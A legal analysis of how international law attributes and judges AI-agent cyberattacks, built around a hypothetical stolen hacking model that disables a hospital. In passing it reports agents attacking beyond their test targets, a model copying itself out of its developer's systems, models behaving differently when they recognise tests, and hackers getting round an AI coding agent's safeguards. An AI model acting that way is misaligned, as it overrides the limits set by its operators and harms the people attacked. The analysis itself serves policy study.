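Under Article 4, the conduct of any state organ is the conduct of the state. The International Law Commission interprets "organ" very broadly, to include courts, legislatures and local authorities as well as armies and intelligence services. Article 4 will matter more as governments start to use AI agents themselves. In its March 2026 cyber strategy, the US government promises to "rapidly adopt and promote agentic AI" for defending and disrupting networks (quoted in Kraprayoon and Ee, *When AI runs the operations*).

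Article 5 covers bodies outside the state's structure if the state's law empowers them to exercise governmental authority, such as a private company that runs a prison. State ownership of a company is not enough. Samuli Haataja, a law lecturer at Griffith University, applies the rule to hacking in a chapter of Liivoja and Väljataga's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (2021), using an example from the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a non-binding study by international lawyers. A state that cannot defend its networks authorises a company to protect them by passive means, and the company exceeds that authority by hacking the attackers back. The state is responsible for the hack because the company was still defending the networks, but it would not be responsible for crimes the company committed for its own profit.

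Under Article 7, the conduct of a state organ or authorised body counts as the act of the state even if it exceeds its authority or ignores its instructions, as long as it acts in an official capacity. In the *Caire* case, two Mexican officers tried to extort money from a Frenchman, failed, took him to a barracks and shot him. An arbitral commission held Mexico responsible because the officers had acted under cover of their rank and used means that came with it. By contrast, the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal decided that an Iran Air agent had acted privately when he demanded extra money to let a passenger with a confirmed ticket board.

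Hackers don't wear uniforms, so it is harder to tell whether they are acting in an official capacity. Haataja suggests that the use of a state's known servers can be evidence that they are. He gives the example of Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site. If an officer misused Stuxnet from the servers its makers had used, he thinks the victim would probably regard the operation as official.

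### Effective control and overall control

States are not normally responsible for what private people do. Article 8 makes an exception for people who act on a state's instructions, or under its direction or control, and any one of the three is enough. Courts have argued mostly about control.

In the 1980s the United States financed, trained and equipped the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, and helped them select targets. Nicaragua sued in the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states. The court held in 1986 that the United States was responsible for its own support, but that this support did not make the contras' abuses American acts. To establish that, Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the contras committed the abuses.

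The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia preferred a looser test in 1999, in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb. It had to decide whether the war in Bosnia was international, which depended on Yugoslavia's relationship with the Bosnian Serb forces. The tribunal held that "overall control" of an organised group is enough. Financing and equipping the group doesn't meet this test. The state must also help plan and supervise the group's military operations, but it doesn't have to order each act. The judges worried that states could otherwise use the lack of specific instructions as an excuse.

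Suppose that State B gave the gang money, servers and training, and that its intelligence officers regularly helped to plan and review the gang's operations but let it launch some by itself, including the attack on the hospital. State B would probably be responsible for the attack under the overall control test, but probably not under the effective control test, because nobody in its government controlled that operation. The overall control test might not apply to a few hackers who barely know one another, because the tribunal meant it for organised groups.

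The ICJ rejected the overall control test for state responsibility in its 2007 judgment in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia. It pointed out that the tribunal tries individuals and had not needed to decide when a state is responsible. The court thought this looser test might suit the question of whether a war is international, but that it stretched the connection between a state's conduct and its responsibility "almost to breaking point". State D will therefore probably have to prove effective control.

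Bosnia had also argued that genocide consists of many acts in different times and places, so the court should consider control over the whole campaign. The court rejected this argument and required control or instructions for each operation in which the violations occurred. State D might make a similar argument about an agent that attacks hundreds of organisations in a month, and it would face the same objection.

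Instructions may be easier to prove than control. Haataja notes that lawyers disagree about how specific the instructions must be, partly because the ICJ did not explain how much activity a single "operation" can include. James Crawford, who led the commission's final work on the articles, thought open-ended instructions could cover acts "conceivably within" their scope. His view suits AI agents, since people often give an agent a goal and leave the details to it. If State B told the gang to disable public services in State D, it could not easily object that its instructions did not mention the hospital.

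### Conduct that a state adopts afterwards

A state can also become responsible for an operation it had nothing to do with at the time. Under Article 11, private conduct becomes a state's act if the state acknowledges it and adopts it as its own. After militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran's leaders approved the occupation and decided to continue it to pressure the United States. The ICJ held that these decisions turned the continuing detention of the hostages into an act of Iran. The court had already found Iran responsible for the earlier period because Iran had failed to protect the embassy.

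According to the United Nations volume, a state has to identify a group's conduct and clearly and unequivocally make it its own, so praise alone is not usually enough. The state can adopt part of what the group did without adopting the rest. Haataja's chapter gives an example from the *Tallinn Manual* in which a state uses its own cyber forces to protect a group from counterattacks so that the group's operation can continue as the state's own. The commission sees good reason to apply a clear and unqualified adoption retroactively if an attack is already over, though few governments will want to claim an attack on a hospital.

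### Does the agent's own choice break the link?

Haataja treats an AI agent as a tool whose acts belong to the people who use it, even when the agent picks the target. He defines autonomy as the ability to pursue a goal without continuous outside instructions, and regards it as control that people exercise in advance. A state might argue instead that, if the agent picked the target, no human being carried out the attack in the way the articles require.

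Haataja tests this view on two programs. Stuxnet's makers could not direct it while it ran, because the computers in the plant it targeted were cut off from outside networks, but they had decided beforehand what it would do. Mayhem won a 2016 contest, run by a US military research agency, in which programs repaired their own software and attacked their rivals' without human help. It decided which flaws to repair, and its choices often surprised its developers. Haataja argues that this difference in predictability does not affect attribution, because people gave both programs their overall goal.

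In one of Haataja's examples, a state tells a private group to disrupt a particular uranium plant with an autonomous program, and the program also disrupts a plant in a third country. Haataja thinks the state would probably be responsible for both disruptions, because the group released the program to carry out its mission and the mistake was incidental to that mission. If the group had programmed it to pursue an unrelated goal, the state would not be responsible for the resulting harm.

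The opposing view is that control weakens as software makes more of its own decisions. Haataja's chapter quotes the legal scholar Rafał Michalczak, who thinks that unpredictable software can "create a gap in the causal link" between a user's actions and their consequences. It also cites a UN trade law commission's suggestion that the usual approach to automated contracts might stop working once systems write new instructions for themselves. Both were discussing other areas of law, but a state could similarly argue that it released a program and never decided to attack a hospital.

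In the next chapter of Liivoja and Väljataga's book, Abhimanyu George Jain doubts that calling autonomy a form of control necessarily solves the problem. He is writing about war crimes, for which a court must find a person with a guilty mind, and there may be no such person if software made the decision. This is a strong objection to convicting a programmer but a weak one to holding a state responsible, since state responsibility usually doesn't require a guilty mind. Jain suggests that where no individual is culpable, it may be better to rely on the responsibility of the warring party.

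Haataja's argument is strongest when a state's own forces release the agent. A state is already responsible for the acts of soldiers who disobey orders, so it would be strange to let the state avoid responsibility by replacing them with less predictable software.

Haataja's argument is harder to apply to hired groups. According to the *Tallinn Manual*, effective control over a cyber operation includes the ability to stop it, which a state may lose once an agent is running on other people's servers. Haataja answers that the state needs to have controlled the group only when the group programmed and released the agent. This seems right, because otherwise a state could escape responsibility by having the agent built without a way to stop it.

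Haataja goes too far, though, when he argues that software cannot act outside its instructions because it cannot act contrary to its programming. Nobody writes a modern AI model's behaviour line by line, and the people who run a stolen model did not train it. OpenAI wanted its agents to attack only the targets in a test, but they broke into Hugging Face. If everything an agent does counts as following instructions, a state could never argue that an agent had gone beyond its mission. It would make more sense to compare what the agent did with what people told it to do. That comparison would not help the gang, because it told its agent to make money by breaking into organisations, which include hospitals.

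*Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force* (Haataja, 2024) treats autonomous cyber software as a tool and argues that it will not be able to choose its own ultimate goals in the foreseeable future. Haataja thinks a state would remain responsible for an agent even if it gave the agent legal personhood, which a European Parliament report once suggested for advanced robots. International law can treat an entity as a state organ if it depends completely on the state, whatever its status under national law.

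### What "state-sponsored" leaves open

Much can remain unclear even when a company names a country, as one real operation shows. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described an operation the company had detected in mid-September and blamed on a Chinese state-sponsored group it called GTG-1002. According to Kraprayoon and Ee, the hackers got around the safeguards of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and built their own software around it to attack about 30 targets.

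The Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes* (2025) reports that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work and people did the rest, and that the hackers broke into some of the targets. According to Anthropic, people also chose the targets. The operation was therefore less autonomous than the attack in the example case.

Anthropic's announcement was a technical attribution, which means identifying the computers and people behind an operation. The company was well placed to do this because the hackers had used its service, and SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reports that it had "high confidence" in its conclusion. Political attribution is a government's decision to publicly blame another government. A government may be sure who was responsible and still say nothing, for example to protect its spies. Jain cites research that describes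 attribution as an art rather than a science, with results that depend on who is asking, for what purpose and how much proof they require.

Legal attribution requires one of the links in the articles. Anthropic's label, "state-sponsored", is not one of them, and it could describe any of the following arrangements. If the hackers were officers of a Chinese ministry acting officially, the operation was China's act under Article 4. If they were private contractors whom officials had told to carry it out, it was China's act under Article 8. If China only gave the group money and general encouragement, the operation was not China's act under the effective control test. Claude's share of the work makes little difference to attribution, because people started the operation and gave Claude its tasks.

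Technical attribution would be harder with a stolen model, because the developer would have no records of its use. Investigators also try to identify attackers by their habitual methods, but if ten groups run the same leaked model, those methods may reveal the model rather than the group.

### Four versions of the hospital attack

Suppose first that State B pays the gang. Payment alone does not make the attack State B's act. The contras received money and other substantial support from the United States, yet their attacks were not attributed to it. Responsibility depends on what State B paid for. If it paid the gang to break into organisations in State D and let the gang choose them, the hospital was arguably within the instructions, and State B would probably be responsible. If it paid for documents from State D's defence ministry, and the gang then sent the agent for the gang's own profit,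 State B would not be responsible.

State B may have told the gang to leave hospitals alone. Article 7 does not apply to private groups, so the United Nations volume gives a different rule for them. If State B had effective control of the operation, it is responsible even though the gang ignored the order. If it only gave instructions, a court would ask whether the attack was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it. State D could argue that an agent with a free choice of targets was likely to pick a hospital eventually.

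If State B merely tolerates the gang, the attack is not State B's act, even if the police know the members' names and a minister praises them on television. That could change if State B adopted the attack, for example by announcing that the hospital's computers would stay locked until State D lifted its sanctions. For toleration alone, State D would do better to complain that State B failed to prevent the harm. That complaint is about State B's own conduct, so State D does not have to attribute the gang's conduct to State B.

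In the clearest case, State B's army downloads the weights and runs the agent, and the attack is State B's act under Article 4. It doesn't matter that a contractor stole the model, that the agent picked the hospital, or that a general had forbidden attacks on hospitals. State B's only real defence on attribution would be that a soldier had used the army's copy for purely private crime. The decision about the Iran Air agent would support that defence, but *Caire* would not if the soldier had relied on his official position.

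The hardest case is an agent that nobody runs any longer. The police might arrest the gang after the agent has copied itself to other servers, and the agent might attack the hospital six months later. If the agent is a tool, the attack is still the act of the people who released it. They were private criminals, so it is not the act of any state. If State B's army had released the agent and then lost contact with it, the same reasoning would make State B responsible, although State B would argue that its control had ended long before the attack.

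If the model had instead copied itself out of the developer's systems without anyone releasing it, State D would have no launch to attribute to a state. The developer is a private company, so its carelessness would not normally be an act of the United States. State D would have to look for an official who could have stopped the agent and didn't. If State D had warned the police in State C about the servers and they had done nothing, their inaction would be State C's conduct, and State C would be responsible if it had a duty to act.

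## Which international rules could an autonomous cyber operation break?

If State B's army ran the agent that disabled the hospital, the attack counts as State B's own act, but State D still has to show that the attack breached an international obligation. Its best claim is that State B violated its sovereignty. It could also argue that State B unlawfully intervened in its affairs or used force, and further rules would apply if the two states were at war. State B will reply that it never meant to attack a hospital, because the agent chose the target, but that reply helps only where the rule requires intent.

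If State D cannot attribute the attack to any state, it can still complain that State B or State C failed to stop it.

### Sovereignty

Sovereignty is a state's supreme authority over its own territory. Flying military aircraft over another country without its consent violates that country's sovereignty, but governments disagree about whether hacking its computers from abroad does. In 2018 the British attorney general, Jeremy Wright, said that sovereignty was a general principle from which no specific rule against hacking followed. On his view, the attack on the hospital is unlawful only if it breaks some other rule. Schmitt (2020) wrote in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and the International Law of Sovereignty and Intervention* that he knew of no other government that had publicly taken this position. Haataja counts France, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand among a growing number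 that treat sovereignty as a rule a cyber operation can break.

Even these states disagree about how much harm an operation must do to breach the rule. Schmitt, who edited the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, thinks physical damage clearly qualifies if it is more than trivial. He says the prevailing view also covers a permanent loss of function, and he would include damage that requires physical repair. For example, a 2012 attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco forced it to replace hard drives. France goes much further and treats any state cyberattack on French digital systems as a breach, while New Zealand does not think every unauthorised intrusion is one.

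State D therefore has a strong claim if the agent ruined the hospital's scanners. Its claim is less certain if the hospital restored everything from backups and lost the $40 million in fees and consultants' bills. Just Security's *WannaCry and the International Law of Cyberspace* argues that a serious disruption of the systems needed for medical care should count as damage, which would support State D, but accepts that the threshold is unsettled.

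A state can also violate another state's sovereignty without doing any damage, by interfering with work that only governments can do or authorise, such as collecting taxes or holding elections. Ordinary medical care doesn't count, since private hospitals provide it in many countries. Schmitt includes a government's response to a pandemic, so State D would have a better argument if the hospital had been running part of such a response.

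State B's lack of intent is no defence to a violation of sovereignty. Schmitt imagines a state that sends an autonomous program to map a foreign network and accidentally damages it. The state meant only to spy, but it has still violated sovereignty if the damage is serious enough. In some areas of law, an honest and reasonable mistake about the facts can excuse a state. Schmitt would not extend that excuse to sovereignty, because the victim would then have to bear the harm caused by the other state's mistake.

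### Intervention in a state's affairs

Governments broadly accept that the ban on intervention applies to hacking, but State D would find a breach harder to prove. In the *Nicaragua* case, the ICJ described a prohibited intervention as coercion over matters a state may decide freely, such as its economic system and foreign policy. Coercion means forcing a state to do something it otherwise wouldn't, or not to do something it otherwise would, and does not include propaganda or criticism.

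If State B only wanted money, it probably did not coerce State D. Schmitt gives the example of a state that secretly uses ransomware against another country's only international port. This is not intervention if the attacker wants the ransom, but it is if the attacker wants to force the country to send its goods through the attacker's own logistics network. State B would break the rule against intervention if it disabled the hospital to make State D lift sanctions.

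The *Tallinn Manual* notes that some of its experts preferred a broader definition, under which depriving a state of control over such a matter is enough. Australia's government takes a similar view. An attack that shut down a country's entire hospital system might then count even if the attacker demanded nothing, but an attack on one hospital probably would not.

This rule does require intent, because coercion implies a purpose. Haataja explains that the intent concerns why the state used the agent, so the state need not have planned each technical effect. If State B released the agent to get sanctions lifted, it had the required intent even though the agent picked the hospital.

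Autonomy matters more if the agent also decides what to demand. Suppose State B's officers told the agent to raise money, and it demanded that State D repeal a law restricting ransom payments. State D would face pressure to change its law, but nobody in State B's government intended this. State B would probably not have broken the rule unless its officers learned of the demand and did not withdraw it.

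### The ban on force

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter prohibits the threat or use of force between states. Many governments decide whether a cyber operation counts as force by comparing its scale and effects with those of a conventional attack. If patients died because the agent disabled their ventilators, State D could plausibly say that State B had used force. State D's case would be much weaker if the agent had locked only the billing system. According to Just Security, it is reasonable to treat a very large disruption of healthcare as force even if nothing is destroyed, but states have not settled the question.

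Haataja finds that the ban on the use of force, like the rule on sovereignty, does not require intent. He imagines an "AI Stuxnet" that, unlike the real program, is given only the goal of disrupting Iran's centrifuges and works out for itself how to do so. If it also wrecked machinery in a second country, the state that released it would have used force against both countries. But it would have unlawfully intervened only in Iran, because that state did not intend to change the second country's policies.

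A use of force does not always entitle the victim to use force in return. Self-defence requires an "armed attack", which most states regard as a graver use of force, although the United States treats the two thresholds as the same. Stroppa's paper for NATO's cyber defence centre, *Autonomous cyber capabilities and unilateral measures of self-help against malicious cyber operations*, found that no state or international organisation had yet described a cyber operation as an armed attack. An operation that costs one hospital $40 million is unlikely to be described as one.

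### Do the existing rules suffice?

Schmitt concludes that autonomy presents few challenges to the rules on sovereignty and intervention. Autonomy makes an operation's consequences harder to predict, but he calls this a problem of fact, not law. Haataja largely agrees, but stresses that a state using AI is more likely to break the rules by accident.

Nuno Marques, a doctoral researcher at Leeds Law School, argued in March 2026 that lawyers should rely less on intent and more on effects, causation and foreseeability. When an opaque system causes harm, it may be impossible to reconstruct what anybody intended. He would hold a state responsible for harm it could reasonably have foreseen when it deployed the system, especially if it had not tested or supervised it enough. Sabotage by an outsider would not usually excuse the state, because techniques such as feeding a model corrupted data are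 well known.

His proposal would change less than it appears to. Intent is already irrelevant to whether an operation violates sovereignty or, on the usual view, the ban on force. Under these rules, a foreseeability test could even help the attacker, since Schmitt would hold a state responsible for damage to another's territory even if nobody could have foreseen it. The two approaches lead to the same result in the example case, because anyone who tells a hacking agent to choose its own victims can foresee that it might choose a hospital.

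Marques's approach would change the ban on intervention most, and there it seems too broad. If foreseeable effects were enough, a state could commit an intervention by carelessly disrupting another government's work, even if it wanted nothing from that government. His worry about opacity is also weaker here, because the relevant intent is that of the officials who released the agent. Their orders and messages may show that intent even if nobody can explain the model's reasoning.

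Scholars, some with technical and military experience, discussed the same question at an online workshop in November 2025. *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (2026), published by the Lieber Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, reports that they were divided. Some thought AI changed only the degree of the problem, because the possible effects of a cyber operation stay the same. Others expected the number and scale of attacks to exceed what states can handle, and wanted lawyers to revisit their conclusions as the technology changes. The institute concluded overall that existing law still applies. Even when a rule is clear, however, most breaches of it may go unanswered.

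### If the two states were at war

In a war, State B could lawfully disable State D's military computers, but not its hospitals. The rule of distinction allows attacks only on military targets, and the Geneva Conventions give hospitals extra protection. The rule of proportionality prohibits an attack on a military target if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Commanders must also take feasible precautions to spare civilians.

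These rules depend heavily on what commanders knew and expected when they launched the attack, so State B may have a better defence in wartime than in peacetime. If its army told the agent to attack only military networks, tested it properly and had good reason to trust it, the army might not have broken the rules when the agent mistook the hospital for a military target. The army would have no such defence if it had told the agent to attack any organisation in State D, because that order does not distinguish between soldiers and civilians.

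*Autonomous Cyber Capabilities Below and Above the Use of Force Threshold* (Margulies, 2020) suggests that a state take four kinds of precaution: study the enemy's network beforehand, have a second system monitor the autonomous one, help repair unintended damage, and regularly review how its agents perform. State B's army could, for example, give a separate program a list of hospital networks and let it block any attack on them. Because this would take few resources, the army would find it hard to justify leaving it out.

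The workshop's participants warned that commanders may be unable to learn enough about an AI system to judge whether relying on it is reasonable. Commanders may have to ask an engineer from the company that supplied it. An army using stolen weights can't ask the developer, and it may have removed the safeguards that would have made the agent refuse to attack a hospital. A court could reasonably treat these facts as reasons the army should have been more cautious.

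Workshop participants also revisited an old dispute about whether data is an "object" under the law of war. If it isn't, a state can delete civilian records without breaking the rules on targeting. Some experts would protect only essential data, but participants objected that it is hard to say when data stops being essential. The dispute matters less for hospitals, because the *Tallinn Manual* treats the data that medical units need to operate as covered by those units' special protection.

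States that have joined the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions must also review each new weapon to determine whether its use would be unlawful. The United States has not joined, but it reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. Reviewers could test how often an agent picks hospitals as targets in a simulated network. But fine-tuning can change the agent's behaviour after the review, so reviewers would need to repeat their tests after every significant change. Even then, a model that recognises a test may behave differently in a real attack.

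### When a state must stop attacks from its territory

If State D cannot attribute the attack to State B, it can rely on due diligence, the rule that a state must not knowingly let anyone use its territory to violate other states' rights. The ICJ stated and applied this rule in 1949 in the *Corfu Channel* case, after two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters and more than 40 sailors died. Britain could not prove who laid the mines, but the court held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had not warned the ships.

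According to *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), a state has a duty of due diligence only if it knows of the potential harm and could take reasonable action with a real chance of preventing or reducing it. Controlling the territory does not by itself prove that the state knew. The state must make a proper effort, but it does not have to succeed.

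In 2015 a group of government experts at the UN agreed on voluntary norms for cyberspace, including one that states should not knowingly allow others to use their territory for internationally wrongful cyber acts. A 2021 report added that a state has the necessary knowledge if it is aware of the activity or if someone has notified it in good faith. States do not have to monitor all activity on their networks.

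Governments disagree about whether states also have a binding duty of due diligence in cyberspace. CCDCOE's *Due diligence*, a guide from NATO's cyber defence centre, lists Australia, France, Germany, Japan and eight others as supporting one. The African Union took the same view in 2024. Britain, Canada, Israel and New Zealand have described due diligence in cyberspace as a voluntary norm. The International Law Commission took up due diligence in general in 2025 but has not settled its legal status. In *Statement on the First Report on Due Diligence in International Law*, Commission member Oyarzábal (2026) thought it premature to decide whether due diligence is an obligation in itself.

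Ridings (2026), who is leading the commission's work on due diligence, explains in *Due Diligence at a Crossroads* that many scholars now see it as a standard of care attached to other duties. On that view, State D would have to name the duty that State C performed carelessly. Coco and de Souza Dias argue in *'Cyber Due Diligence'* that international law already contains a patchwork of protective duties, which would make this easier. They reject the idea that states have no duty to be careful in cyberspace unless they accept a special rule for it.

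### State C and the rented servers

State C probably has no responsibility before anyone tells it about the attack. The company that rents out the servers may have noticed something odd, but its knowledge is not automatically attributed to the government. State C's legal position changes once State D traces the attack and warns it.

Austria's government describes a very similar case, which CCDCOE reproduces. A criminal group encrypts the files of another state's foreign ministry and demands a ransom. The victim traces the activity to the state where the group operates and notifies that state, which rejects the allegation and refuses to investigate. Austria considers this a breach even though the victim cannot attribute the attack to the state. By the same reasoning, State C would have to investigate State D's warning and, if it had the power, order the company to disconnect the gang's servers.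 State B would also have to act against the gang if it knew what the gang was doing.

State C could object that the UN norm does not cover a gang working for itself, because normally only states can commit internationally wrongful acts. The wider wording in *Corfu Channel* helps State D here, and Costa Rica expressly applies the duty to ransomware whether or not a state is behind it. State C could also object that the harm was too small. Denmark requires significant harm, not minor disruption. The Czech Republic requires serious adverse consequences but gives attacks on healthcare facilities as a possible example, so $40 million of damage to a hospital would probably be enough.

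Speed is a more practical problem. If the attack on the hospital lasted as long as the one on Hugging Face, State D would have about two and a half days to find the servers and convince State C, whose police would then have to act. An agent could also copy itself to servers in another country before the police arrived. State C would not be responsible if it made a reasonable effort to stop the attack and failed.

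Some argue that states should have to look for attacks even before anyone warns them. Oyarzábal notes that lawyers have long tied due diligence to the vigilance expected of a good government, and that better technology raises the standard for what a state should know. If automated tools made rogue agents easy to detect, State C would find it harder to claim that it did not know about them. But a strict duty to look for attacks would require governments to monitor far more private internet traffic, and several governments reject general monitoring.

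### Must the United States make developers guard their weights?

State D might blame the United States for letting the developer store a dangerous model carelessly. *Corfu Channel* offers little support for this claim, because storing weights does not violate State D's rights and the US government did not know that this contractor would steal them. The attack also came from servers in State C, not in the United States.

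A better basis is the duty to prevent significant harm across borders. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on hazardous activities would require a state to take all appropriate measures to prevent such harm or at least reduce the risk. But the articles cover activities whose physical consequences may cause harm, such as running a chemical plant that could poison a river. Costa Rica would extend the duty to non-physical harm, including harm caused through computers. That is one government's view, and the harm in the example case also came about through the actions of a contractor and a gang.

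State D could also cite the ICJ's July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, which said that a state can be responsible for failing to regulate private companies' emissions. State D could argue by analogy that the United States must regulate companies whose models could disable foreign hospitals. *Interlinkages between human rights, climate action and due diligence obligations of states* (2026), an abstract of an article by Surya Subedi, suggests that the court turned due diligence from a fairly soft principle into a powerful standard.

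If a court accepted the analogy, the United States would point to California's SB 53. State D would reply that that law sets no minimum level of security. The United States would probably win today, because countries have not clearly accepted a duty to make companies guard model weights. That could change if governments agreed on which models are dangerous and how companies should protect them.

### The leak of the NSA's hacking tools

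The closest historical test came in April 2017, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that the NSA had apparently built. One of them, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. IBTimes UK's *Did the NSA know it was hacked?* reports that the agency had used EternalBlue for five years and had told Microsoft about the leak. Microsoft released a patch in March, a month before the tools became public.

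In May 2017 someone used the EternalBlue exploit in WannaCry, a program that spread between computers and locked their files for a $300 ransom. According to Just Security, it affected between 230,000 and 300,000 computers in over 150 countries. Nobody had specifically targeted England's health services, but it hit at least 81 of the 236 trusts that run them, and hospitals had to cancel appointments and operations.

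Fortune (2017) reported that Microsoft compared the leak to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the US military. US officials defended the way they handled software flaws, but did not confirm that the tool came from the NSA. An article in The Wire argued that the United States had breached voluntary UN norms on preventing the spread of malicious tools and on sharing remedies for software flaws, but conceded that those norms were far too weak to hold anyone responsible.

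No state is publicly known to have brought an international claim against the United States over the leak of NSA hacking tools. This is evidence against a binding duty to guard such tools, because a claim would have been simpler than one over stolen model weights. The NSA is part of the US government, so its carelessness would have been US conduct. But the lack of claims does not prove that the victims thought the leak was lawful. Many were US allies, some had similar tools, and a patch had been available for two months. Governments might react differently to a leak of weights, because no single patch could stop a stolen model from finding new flaws.

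In December 2017 the United States and Britain publicly blamed North Korea for the WannaCry attack, which North Korea denied. A Just Security article concluded that WannaCry was not coercive but had arguably violated the sovereignty of several states. It also argued that parts of the attack could count as force even if the attackers did not know which computers would be hit, as long as the kind of harm was foreseeable. An attacker who lets an AI agent choose the victims is in much the same position, because that attacker also may not know which computers will be hit.

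### Stealing weights by espionage

If State B's intelligence service had stolen the weights itself, the United States might have no claim under international law, because no general rule forbids states from spying on one another. Schmitt and Haataja both report that cyber espionage with little or no other effect is generally considered lawful between states, though Schmitt cites scholars who disagree. The thief could still face trial in an American court under the Economic Espionage Act.

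However, the way the spies got the weights could be unlawful. Damaging the developer's servers could violate American sovereignty. France and Iran appear to treat any unauthorised penetration of their systems as a violation, so a theft from the French developer Mistral might lead to a stronger protest. Britain would struggle to make the same complaint, since it denies that the rule exists.

In 2015 the United States and China promised not to steal trade secrets through hacking to give their companies a commercial advantage, and the G20 countries soon endorsed a similar commitment. These are political promises, and they cover only theft for commercial advantage. A government that steals a hacking model for its army can therefore say that it wanted a military advantage. If it then uses the model to attack a hospital, the attack is a separate act, and the government cannot defend it by arguing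 that the spying was lawful.

### Reparation and countermeasures

A state that breaks international law must stop the violation and make full reparation. State B would owe State D compensation for the $40 million, including any lost income that State D could prove. State C would owe less, because its wrong was failing to stop the attack after the warning. If the hospital had lost $25 million by then, State C could owe at most $15 million, and only for losses that a reasonable response would have prevented.

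If State B refuses to comply, State D can take countermeasures, which are normally unlawful acts that are allowed in response to another state's breach. For instance, it could disrupt a State B government network until State B stops the attack or pays. State D must aim to restore compliance, not to punish, and cannot use force. Its countermeasures must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible. The Articles on State Responsibility also require State D to call on State B to comply and give notice first, except in urgent cases. France, the Netherlands, Britain and the United States reject a strict notice requirement for cyber operations.

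A state may take countermeasures only against a state that has broken international law. State D could not take them against State C merely because the servers were there. Under Denmark's position, State D could take countermeasures if State C had ignored the warning, because State C would have failed to exercise due diligence. A government that considers due diligence voluntary could not justify countermeasures on that ground.

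State D may want its own agents to counterattack, since a human might respond too late. Stroppa doubts that current systems can judge whether an attack is unlawful, whether a state is responsible for it and what response would be proportionate. If State D's defensive agent traces the attack to State C and wipes the rented servers there, which also hold a local clinic's records, State D has probably violated State C's sovereignty. It cannot excuse itself by saying that its agent made the decision. If State C's defences also respond automatically, two states with no prior dispute could be attacking each other within minutes.

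Under the International Law Commission's commentary, a state that takes countermeasures does so at its own risk if it has misjudged the situation. A minority of the *Tallinn Manual*'s experts would excuse an honest and reasonable mistake. Margulies would also give victims some leeway, because strict limits favour whoever attacks first, but only if they have taken feasible precautions. *Corfu Channel* suggests that courts may be less forgiving. Three weeks after mines damaged two British warships in Albanian waters, the British navy swept the channel without Albania's permission, partly to collect evidence. The ICJ held that the sweep violated Albania's sovereignty, even though it also held Albania responsible for the explosions.

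Necessity is probably State D's best legal basis for disabling the servers during the attack. A state may rely on it to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger, even if it doesn't know who the attacker is. The action must be the only way to remove the danger and must not seriously harm another state's essential interests. Disabling the servers to save patients on ventilators could meet this test, but doing so to recover locked invoices could not. An automated system would have to distinguish between these cases. Necessity also no longer justifies the action once the attack is over.

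Stroppa considers retorsion safer for automated systems. Retorsion is an unfriendly act that breaks no obligation, so State D does not have to prove that anyone else broke the law. State D could expel State B's diplomats, cut off aid or block traffic from the rented servers at its own border, but only blocking traffic is sensible to automate.

### Who could bring a claim?

The claim would belong to State D, not the hospital. State D could sue over the violation of its own sovereignty, but if it sued only on behalf of a private hospital, it would normally have to wait until the hospital had sought a remedy in the accused state's courts. State D could also drop the case for diplomatic reasons, and international law does not clearly require it to pass any compensation on to the hospital.

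State D would then need a court. The ICJ can hear a dispute only if both states have consented, either in advance or for that case, and most states have not accepted its jurisdiction in general. State B would have little reason to agree. Even if State D won, it might not be paid quickly. The ICJ ordered Albania to pay Britain about £844,000 in 1949, and the two countries did not settle the debt until the 1990s.

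## Why is there no treaty on autonomous cyber operations, and what has been proposed?

States could agree by treaty which autonomous cyber attacks to ban, how carefully companies must guard model weights, who pays for the damage and which court hears the dispute. Such a treaty would settle much of what State D would have to argue about after the attack on the hospital, but none exists. Older treaties on crime, AI and trade secrets each cover part of the example case. Two sets of international talks come close to the subject, but the talks on autonomous weapons concentrate on physical weapons, and the UN's new body on cyber security has only begun to discuss AI.

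### The nearest treaties

The Council of Europe's Budapest Convention of 2001 is the oldest major treaty on computer crime. About 80 states have joined it, including the United States and most of Europe but not Russia or China. Members must make it a crime to break into computers, damage data or disrupt systems, and they must help one another investigate. After a two-day attack, the treaty's most useful provision could be its 24-hour contact points. If State C and State D had both joined, State D's police could use one to ask State C to preserve the gang's server records.

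The convention's hacking offences apply only "when committed intentionally". The gang meets that condition, but a company whose test agents stray into somebody else's computers probably doesn't, for the same reason that it may escape the American hacking statute. Companies can also be liable when poor supervision lets a person under their authority commit an offence for their benefit. That rule doesn't apply here, because an agent is not a person and the gang was not under the developer's authority. Distributing a hacking tool is also an offence if the tool was designed or adapted mainly for crime and the distributor intends criminals to use it. An ordinary general-purpose model doesn't meet this definition, but the gang's altered copy might.

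The UN Convention against Cybercrime opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. About 70 states, including Russia and China, signed it there along with the EU, but the United States did not. The convention needs 40 ratifications to take effect and does not appear to have reached that number. Its hacking offences closely follow those in the Budapest Convention and also require intent, but it does more for victims. Each party must, subject to its own law, set up procedures for victims to seek compensation. If State B's police seized the gang's money, the hospital might get some of it that way. Neither treaty creates a fund for victims whose attackers have no money or stay hidden.

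The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights opened for signature in September 2024. Regardless of anyone's intent, it requires parties to address the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to provide remedies when those systems violate human rights. Patients who lost medical care could perhaps use it. But it excludes national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights. The break-in at Hugging Face might fall within that exception, but the storage of an unreleased model probably would not. The convention takes effect once five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members. The United States signed it in 2024 but has not ratified it.

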